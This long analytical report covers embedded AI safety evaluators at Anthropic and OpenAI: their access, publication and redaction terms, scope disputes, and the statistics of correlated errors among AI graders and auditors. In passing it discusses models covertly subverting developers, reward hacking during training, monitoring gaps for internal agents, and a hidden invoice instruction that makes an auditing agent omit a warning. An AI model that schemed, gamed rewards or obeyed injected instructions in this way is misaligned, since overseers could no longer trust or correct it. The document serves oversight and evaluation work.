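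One of the two people described other measures under discussion. The developer's employees might observe the embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer might be barred from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation. Staff are less likely to admit a problem to an evaluator when a colleague is sitting in, and the observer also learns which problems the evaluator is looking for before any report exists. A ban on working for two developers would leave an evaluator without another placement if its host became unhappy. It would also prevent the evaluator from noticing that one company takes a precaution that the other does not. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR is among the four outside assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements on November 16, so it seems to have avoided an organization-wide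 ban.

Reuters, which also saw a contract, reports that the terms AI developers already use with some evaluators can bar them from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask for such clauses, which do little harm when the supplier provides office software. Their effect on an embedded evaluator depends on how the contract defines "confidential." Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is nonpublic, so if all of it counts as confidential, the developer has something close to a veto over the whole report.

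Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions and work with evaluators. It said that in current talks it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

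Reuters attributes the main claims to unnamed sources, and anyone involved in a negotiation may gain from leaking the other side's demands. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, because a right to approve new firms' reports is editorial control. OpenAI's reply is compatible with the story, since a company that can redact all confidential information has little need to approve the rest.

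One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by October 8. That was before Reuters published its account, so the article can't have caused the change, though the companies may already have known that reporters were asking questions. The open letter, Amodei's public promise and the evaluators' refusal to sign are other possible reasons. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly," that they give something up for their privileged access.

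### Three tiers of access

On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced a three-tier system, which a second Reuters article describes.

First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and previously published a pilot review of the preceding report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but the evaluators may publicly challenge the redactions. The reports on the announcement do not name any second-tier evaluators.

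METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto these findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can then say publicly what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal, without revealing the material.

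Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) are excluded, but accounts differ on what the exclusion means. Reuters reports that this material is off limits to METR, while an earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic may redact it, and mentions only "certain" details of the architecture. METR could still use architectural details in reaching its conclusions if it were only barred from publishing them, but if it can't read them, its assessment could miss risks that depend on the design. The open letter allows an exception to access only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, so withholding the architecture from METR would not meet the letter's fifth condition.

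Accenture's tier is not reported. It can't be the third, and Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture is also a new evaluator, so Anthropic can probably approve its reports for now. If so, Accenture, the evaluator that Anthropic pays and does the most other business with, has less freedom to publish than the one that takes no company money.

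SecureBio's place in the first tier seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement to Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control what they published. SecureBio had published a pilot review, yet it still needs approval for the next one. Anthropic may have been referring only to METR, or may have thought that one pilot did not count. It has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. That is a reasonable way to build trust, but it also means that Anthropic will judge SecureBio, and may promote it, soon after SecureBio has reviewed Anthropic.

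Even a rarely used approval right can distort what readers see. Suppose first-tier evaluators complete ten reviews, four of them critical. If Anthropic approved every favorable review but only half of the critical ones, readers would see eight reviews, of which two (25 percent) were critical, when the true share was 40 percent. Readers couldn't detect this from the published reviews alone, but they could notice missing reports if Anthropic announced every review when it began.

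### The nine decision rights compared

The table shows who holds each of the nine decision rights, based on the public announcements and what Anthropic told Reuters. "Not reported" means that no public account of the terms establishes who holds the right. This entry appears most often in Accenture's column.

| Decision right | Accenture (Faculty) | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
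| Scope | Broad list of work announced; who can change it is not reported | Broad: risks, incidents and practices | Narrow: one chapter of a risk report |
| Pass criteria | Not reported | METR | Not reported |
| Access and time | Anthropic; employee-like access promised | Anthropic; employee-like access granted, with three exclusions | Anthropic; limited access |
| Methods | Not reported | METR | Not reported |
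| Conclusions | Not reported | METR | SecureBio writes them, but Anthropic must approve publication |
| Publication and redaction | Probably Anthropic, as for other new firms | METR publishes; Anthropic redacts; METR may object in public | Anthropic approves |
| Custody and amendment | Not reported | METR keeps its published reports; custody of working files is not reported | Not reported |
| Renewal | Anthropic, for both money and access | Anthropic, for access only | Anthropic, which may also grant wider access |

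Anthropic chooses all three evaluators and can end their access, so even METR's strong terms last only as long as Anthropic wants them to. METR's team also works on Anthropic's hardware, so its notes and logs may be stored on computers that Anthropic controls. If a dispute arose after the team had left, METR might have to ask Anthropic for the evidence for its own report.

### What METR has published since

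METR's work at Anthropic began well before the October announcement. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. After the announcement, METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, one on October 20 and the other on November 5.

It also published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The study examined how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company, and it shows how a right to publish findings can be limited in practice. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of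 the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information in the post. That right is far broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The study may have run under separate terms from those of the embedded team, or the categories may allow more than the announcement suggested. Until either organization explains the difference, it will remain unclear whether the October limits apply to everything METR writes about Anthropic.

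The redactions matter more than they would in a study with a clear-cut answer, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain about what it meant. Outsiders can't check whether METR chose the best interpretation. Boero (2026) wrote in October, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. That has held for their conclusions, and METR was free to disclose the redactions, which is clearly better than a report with silent cuts.

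### Paid and limited arrangements as a first step

The best argument for starting this way is that the alternative for now is probably no embedded evaluation. There is no pooled fund to pay for it and no law that sets its terms, and developers keep training new models. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, another evaluator, describes embedded evaluation as a good first step and public outside assessment as urgently needed. Evaluators are also few, and a large consultancy with money to hire and train more could increase their number faster than grants to nonprofits have.

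Limits on new evaluators also have a rationale, because a firm that has never worked inside an AI developer may not know which details would help a rival or an attacker, and a mistake can't be undone after publication. METR once needed developers' approval for some reports and later disputed redactions in public, which suggests that such limits can loosen. However, METR had its own money and a strong reputation, so it could walk away from bad terms. Faculty would lose a paying client if it did the same, so METR's progress is a poor guide to what a paid evaluator can obtain.

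Some critics think that even METR's arrangement is too small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from the security industry. Several were positive, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and test results, and would leave some things unreviewed. He called the arrangement a pilot and wanted the team to grow as the models become more capable. Apollo Research similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or too little access, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

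Krell also objected to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. He cited differences in numbers and experience, but the difference in authority is larger. Anthropic can already choose its evaluators and limit what they read, and it could end METR's access after a bad report. A bank has none of these powers over its examiners.

An arrangement that starts with direct payment may become permanent. After five years and a billion dollars from each side, Accenture would have trained staff, established methods and a close working relationship with Anthropic, and a new public fund might find few other evaluators able to take over. Regulators might also copy the arrangement just because it existed. In Gujarat, it took nearly two decades for even part of the original audit system to change. Anthropic could reduce this risk by committing now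 to a date or event that ends direct payment, such as the opening of a pooled fund, and by publishing what an evaluator must do to leave the first tier.

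## OpenAI's four outside assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations whose staff would work inside the company. The terms give these assessors more freedom to publish than OpenAI allowed before, and more than seemed likely during the October negotiations. But each assessor covers a narrow subject, and the main dispute since then has been about what they may examine.

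OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four outside assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; records of flagged behavior; some staff |
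| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own platform |

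Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries out answers and learns from rewards. METR may also test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two organizations had agreed to this only in outline.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and both sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027. The length of METR's and Goodfire's work is less clear.

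The four assessors also differ in how they are paid. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organization nor its staff will take payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR refuses company money as a rule. OpenAI gives Apollo the tools and computing power for its tests, but it is unclear whether OpenAI also pays Apollo or Goodfire a fee. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out a general policy of offering every outside assessor payment, which some decline, and never tying that payment to the results.

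### From approval to redaction

That 2025 post also printed excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors. An assessor had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything the assessor discovered by using them. In one excerpt, the terms of the contract were also confidential, so an assessor under those terms could be unable to publish a finding or explain why.

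OpenAI still used its approval right in 2026. METR (2026) disclosed in a note on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Lawyers can check whether a report reveals secrets, but a communications team is also responsible for the company's reputation.

Apollo's agreement is considerably better. The blogger thezvi quotes its main disclosure terms. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Each report will give Apollo's methods, conclusions and limits, including the questions it could not assess.

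OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

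The word "simply" leaves OpenAI some room to redact embarrassing findings when it also has a permitted reason. It could often have one, because almost any unfavorable finding from inside the company will rest on confidential material. Apollo could point out the gap, but OpenAI's motive would be very hard to prove.

A similar rule covers what OpenAI shows Apollo. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because the data could look bad.

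### A finding that rests on an interview

Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns from conversations with employees. It can do so only if OpenAI formally attests to the information (confirms it in an official statement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Apollo may discuss confidential subjects only with employees whom OpenAI has authorized, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

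In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor for one group of internal AI agents was switched off for eleven days. This is directly relevant to Apollo's work, because OpenAI can hardly be confident that no agent attempted subversion while the monitor was off.

| What happens | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|
| The engineer is not authorized, and gives up on learning that Apollo must involve OpenAI | Nothing about the outage, since Apollo never hears of it |
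| The engineer is authorized, and OpenAI attests to the outage | The outage, apart from any confidential details that OpenAI has removed |
| OpenAI declines to attest, but Apollo finds an eleven-day gap in the monitoring records | The outage, on the strength of the records and subject to the same redactions |
| OpenAI declines, and the records are out of scope or withheld for security reasons | That OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits the conclusions, but not the outage |
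| OpenAI attests, then has the dates and the number of agents removed | That monitoring had a gap, and how the missing details affect the conclusion |

The fourth outcome is the most troubling of those in which Apollo hears about the outage. Readers would know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not whether it was an eleven-day outage or an office rumor. Apollo would know about the outage and still have to write as if it didn't know whether the outage had happened.

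The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can misremember, repeat gossip or hold a grudge, and a safety report shouldn't present an unchecked remark as a finding. But when Apollo can't access the records, the rule makes OpenAI the judge of evidence against itself. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined and which of Apollo's conclusions the refusals affected.

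Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the most worrying behavior appears in a model that OpenAI never releases, the public may not hear of it from Transluce, even if that behavior is why OpenAI held the model back.

Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This prevents the staff who negotiate redactions from keeping a finding from the board, though the public may still not see it.

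### How scope limits what a free report can say

Whoever has the right to set an assessment's scope can limit the report without editing it, because even an assessor that is entirely free to publish has no findings about a system it never examined.

OpenAI did not pick easy questions for Apollo. Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that it thought any developer must be able to make with confidence:

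1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. People would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI's description of the pilot contains nearly the same four claims, so Apollo largely wrote the questions. But the claims are much broader than Apollo's access, which is limited to particular models and periods. "Never attempted", for example, covers every day on which anyone at OpenAI used the model.

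Some arithmetic shows how much a clean result could leave open. Suppose Apollo checks 30,000 transcripts, drawn at random from one period of internal use, and finds no attempt at subversion. If a share *p* of all the transcripts contain an attempt, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)^30,000

This probability falls to about 5 percent when *p* is 1 in 10,000, so Apollo could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher than that. But if OpenAI's models produced 10 million transcripts in the period, as many as 1,000 attempts would still be consistent with the result. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognize every attempt, and it provides no evidence about other models or months.

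The choice of which run to examine is therefore very important. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had treated "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). That part is reinforcement learning.

Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply. Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the assessors had access to transcripts, monitors, staff and the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

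Both men could be partly right. OpenAI's November announcement split Apollo's work into two stages, so Chen may have been describing the first stage and Meinke both stages. But even for the first stage, the announcement promised access to selected models, in the plural, and a single run seems narrower than that. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the two accounts conflict, because neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not specified which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

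In earlier joint research, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. A reinforcement learning run that uses more computing power than any before it is therefore a sensible place to start looking for such problems. But studying that run can't support a claim about internal use, which happens elsewhere and may involve other models. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

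That outcome would be honest, but readers could easily mistake it for a mild one. Apollo could avoid this by stating, for each of the four claims, whether it found evidence for it, found evidence against it, or lacked the access to judge.

METR seems to be looking at the same run. It sets its own priorities and chooses its own searches and experiments within that run, and its results could provide a useful check on Apollo's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behavior. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

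Other important subjects fall outside all four assessments. None of the assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so even four accurate, favorable reports would leave that question open. The first phase concerns alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it doesn't set out to measure how much a released model could help someone build a biological weapon. Transluce is to examine how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions in a follow-up in 2027.

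### Whether the agreements meet Altman's pledge

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The pilots fall short of that, and the clearest evidence comes from Transluce, one of the assessors. It writes that its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had but is not comparable to an employee's.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that the scopes of the assessments were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees discuss problems on Slack before anyone writes a formal document, so an assessor who can read only finished safety documents may miss objections that were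 left out of them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve members of some assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses, but the assessors' own announcements support both points. OpenAI can screen Transluce's people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic.

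Apollo accepted less access than it had recently said was needed. At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo reasoned that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. The pilot improves on testing only the finished model, since Apollo can query versions saved during training, but it does much less to show how OpenAI's staff follow the company's procedures from day to day.

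OpenAI says this is a first phase and that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet. In a statement to NPR, the American public radio network, spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

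ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord sets an easier standard, since it asks for independent evaluation but not employee-like access. thezvi notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge, which he reads as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge. He still welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible.

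Three former OpenAI safety researchers are more critical. In statements that thezvi collected, all three treat the agreements as a retreat from the pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

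The first phase does not deliver what Altman promised, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows that a developer can offer more. The next round of agreements will make it easier to judge whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or only delayed it. The terms of Transluce's 2027 assessment will be an early test, because both sides have said that it should involve broader and deeper access.

### The October dismissals

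OpenAI dismissed those three researchers in October 2026, after they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. Two of the three linked the dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and the company could punish the breach, the help or both. Judging the dismissals fairly would require knowing what each person shared and with whom, what the rules said, and whether a manager had approved. thezvi takes no position on whether OpenAI was justified. The three also have a personal reason to criticize their former employer, although their objections to the agreements rest on published terms that anyone can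 check.

Even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious. An engineer who knows about the monitor in the invented case may be unsure which details the rules allow her to share. She could lose her job for saying too much, but faces no penalty for saying too little. Formal conversations with Apollo must also be recorded, and the team works on OpenAI's equipment, so she may assume that her employer can find out what she said.

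An evaluator's access depends partly on whether staff are willing to talk. An evaluator can search documents for answers to its own questions, but employees can also point out questions it has missed. As Von Arx put it, they "help you find your blind spots." Even if Apollo's contract listed a hundred authorized employees, Apollo could learn little if most of them gave careful, empty answers. The effect would also be nearly invisible, because Apollo can report a refused attestation but not a conversation an employee avoided.

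Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR. OpenAI could reduce the fear by giving authorized employees written permission to discuss anything within the scope of an assessment, and by promising not to discipline them for honest mistakes. Other employees would need another safe route, such as a direct line to the Safety and Security Committee.

### Goodfire's platform as a second interest

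Of the four assessors' work, Goodfire's is the least like an independent assessment. Its researchers will use Goodfire's interpretability platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs, debug unwanted behavior and improve alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings as it progresses. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to a check on OpenAI's claims.

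The platform gives Goodfire a second interest in the outcome. Reporting that the platform found and fixed a serious problem inside OpenAI would help sell it, while reporting that it missed one would hurt business, and upsetting a prominent user might too. Goodfire may also look mainly for problems that its tools detect well. All of this could happen without bad faith, since people who build a tool generally believe in it.

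According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its owners know that OpenAI might make another offer, and a hostile public report could make one less likely.

OpenAI's protocols for the whole program include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably limit how soon people can move between an assessor and a developer. With disclosure, readers would know about Goodfire's commercial interest, but the interest would remain. A cooling-off period for individuals would do little to reduce a company's interest in selling its product.

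A second team could help more. If Goodfire and METR examined the same training run separately, METR could find misbehavior in its transcripts that Goodfire's platform had missed. The comparison would be useful only if both recorded their findings before seeing each other's and Goodfire published its misses as well as its successes.

Apollo has a milder form of the same problem. It promotes its own monitoring product, Watcher, while assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion. A finding that existing monitoring is too weak could be correct and also help sell Watcher. Apollo could address this by stating in its reports whether OpenAI uses or is considering Watcher, and by keeping the people who sell it away from the assessment.

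## Evaluators that run on the technology they evaluate

The METR-led team that investigated the Hugging Face attack took no fee from OpenAI, but it used OpenAI's models to help analyze what OpenAI's agents had done. If those models tend to overlook the same things as the agents, the team could have missed something even if nobody was trying to hide it.

A provider can affect an evaluation record in this way without paying for the work or reading a draft. Four roles make it possible.

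| Provider's role | How the record could change | What supports the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Its model grades the answers | The grader may favor answers like its own, or share their errors | Experiments on many models |
| Its cloud hosts the test | The provider could see the questions, or one fault could affect both the test and the system under test | Reasoning about how such systems work |
| Its software logs the results | The provider could alter the records, or the software could cut them short | Reasoning, plus measurements of incomplete records |
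| It owns the evaluation company | The owner could decide which tests, graders and rival models the product supports | An announced purchase, but no demonstrated bias |

### Three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol for grading the independence of audits of AI agents, including audits that other agents carry out. Each audit gets three grades from 0 to 3. Professional auditing codes, by contrast, treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money.

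| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Model family and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | Nothing, since it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Changes by the agent, because the provider keeps the logs |
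| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Later changes by the operator or provider, because the records carry signatures and an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Invention of records in the first place, because special hardware certifies which code produced them |

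The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because one weakness is enough to let someone get an undeserved good report. A regulator's own auditor would score 0 if it used the audited company's model and relied on the agent's account of itself. If a company won't disclose what its system is built from, the audit can score at most 1 for shared components. AI may gather evidence at any grade, but a named person has to issue the opinion.

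The Hugging Face investigation scores at most 1 on this rubric because OpenAI supplied the logs, and the team's financial independence doesn't raise that score.

Ghanem and Al-Bander support the protocol with arguments and a mathematical model, not with measurements of real audits. In their example, an agent matches a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts. Internal auditors then have a second agent, built on the same model family, repeat the matching from the provider's logs. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice that makes the first agent omit a warning, the same trick will probably work on the second. If an employee later rewrites the log, neither agent can detect the change. This audit scores 0 even though it has a real audit team.

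In the model, the second agent catches and the team reports 5.9 percent of the faults that the first agent missed in two of the four fault types, and none in the other two. The 5.9 percent is the product of two numbers that rest on assumptions, a 9.9 percent chance that the second agent catches the fault and a 60 percent chance that the team reports it. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The zero is more reliable, because no auditor can find a change that leaves no trace.

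In the model, an internal team with different technology and tamper-evident logs also detects far more (at least 51.6 percent of faults of every type) than an outside firm that uses the audited company's AI model family (8.9 percent for the worst types). That would make shared technology a bigger problem than who pays. But the model assumes that an auditor paid by its client reports 90 percent of what it catches. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants reported only about an eighth as many particulate violations as the re-measurements found. If AI auditors reported as small a share, having a third party pay them would multiply the model's detections by about eight, instead of raising them by a ninth. The comparison is rough, since some auditors in Gujarat probably never took the measurements, but it shows that the ranking depends heavily on the untested 90 percent figure.

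The overall grade also doesn't show how well an audit finds the faults that are hardest for it. In the model, audits with a grade of 1 find anywhere from 0 to 51.6 percent of those faults, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. They acknowledge that people who propose such a framework may have an interest in the market for audits.

### The chance that both checks miss a fault

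The case for grading shared components rests on a short calculation. Suppose the system's own check misses a fault with probability p_A, and the auditor misses it with probability p_B. The chance that both miss it is p_A × p_B if the misses are unrelated, and higher if the two tend to miss the same faults.

To see how much higher, record each check as 1 if it misses and 0 if it catches the fault. The average of such a variable is its miss rate *p*, and its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The product of the two variables is 1 only when both checks miss, so their covariance is

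P(both miss) − p_A p_B

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1−p_A) p_B(1−p_B))

With miss rates of 10 percent each and a correlation of 0.5, this is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5 percent

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the system's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
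| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If a system's own check misses 100 out of 1,000 faults, an auditor whose misses are unrelated to the system's would catch 90 of those 100. An auditor whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the system's would catch only 45, even though both auditors catch 90 percent of all faults. Readers therefore can't judge what an audit adds from the auditor's accuracy alone.

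Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair among *n* auditors has correlation ρ, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of n ÷ (1 + (n−1)ρ) unrelated auditors. When ρ is 0.5, this equivalent number never exceeds two, however many auditors are hired. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI graders from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. They did not re-examine how Kohli derived the two-vote figure, and the graders scored text rather than auditing systems.

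The correlation between pairs of reviewers also doesn't determine how often a whole panel will fail. If nine reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between pairs, all nine might miss the same 4.6 percent if there are some faults that every reviewer misses, or fewer than 1 percent if faults only differ in difficulty. Researchers would need to test panels of at least three reviewers on known faults to find out which figure is closer.

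### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The HELM leaderboard dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent.

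Sharing a developer raised agreement between models on HELM by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, as strong models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Choosing a grader from another company therefore offers less protection than it seems to. The company name also does not always show what a model shares with others. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

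These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the ρ in the formula. A shared mistake can enter a record through grading. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the grader. The grading model also understated the accuracy of models better than itself. In a safety test, a grader that lacks some knowledge of biology could dismiss a workable dangerous procedure as useless, and the evaluator would then understate the risk.

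Two smaller studies tested better-known models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because even forecasters with no common source err together when an unlikely event happens. Some answers may also have leaked into the models' training data. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions. All four got the same six wrong, though not always with the same answer. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both usually chose it consistently across repeated runs. The test was exploratory and too small to give a reliable rate, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that an answer is right.

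### Judges that favor their own family

A model used as a judge may favor its own answers and be prone to the same mistakes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practicing American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

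The researchers measured bias by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. Counting how often a judge preferred its own answer would have confused bias with quality. Claude Opus 5 did so in 99.4 percent of comparisons, but the panel as a whole also ranked its answers best. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced the average by less than a tenth of a place, and removing the grading criteria made almost no difference. In 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

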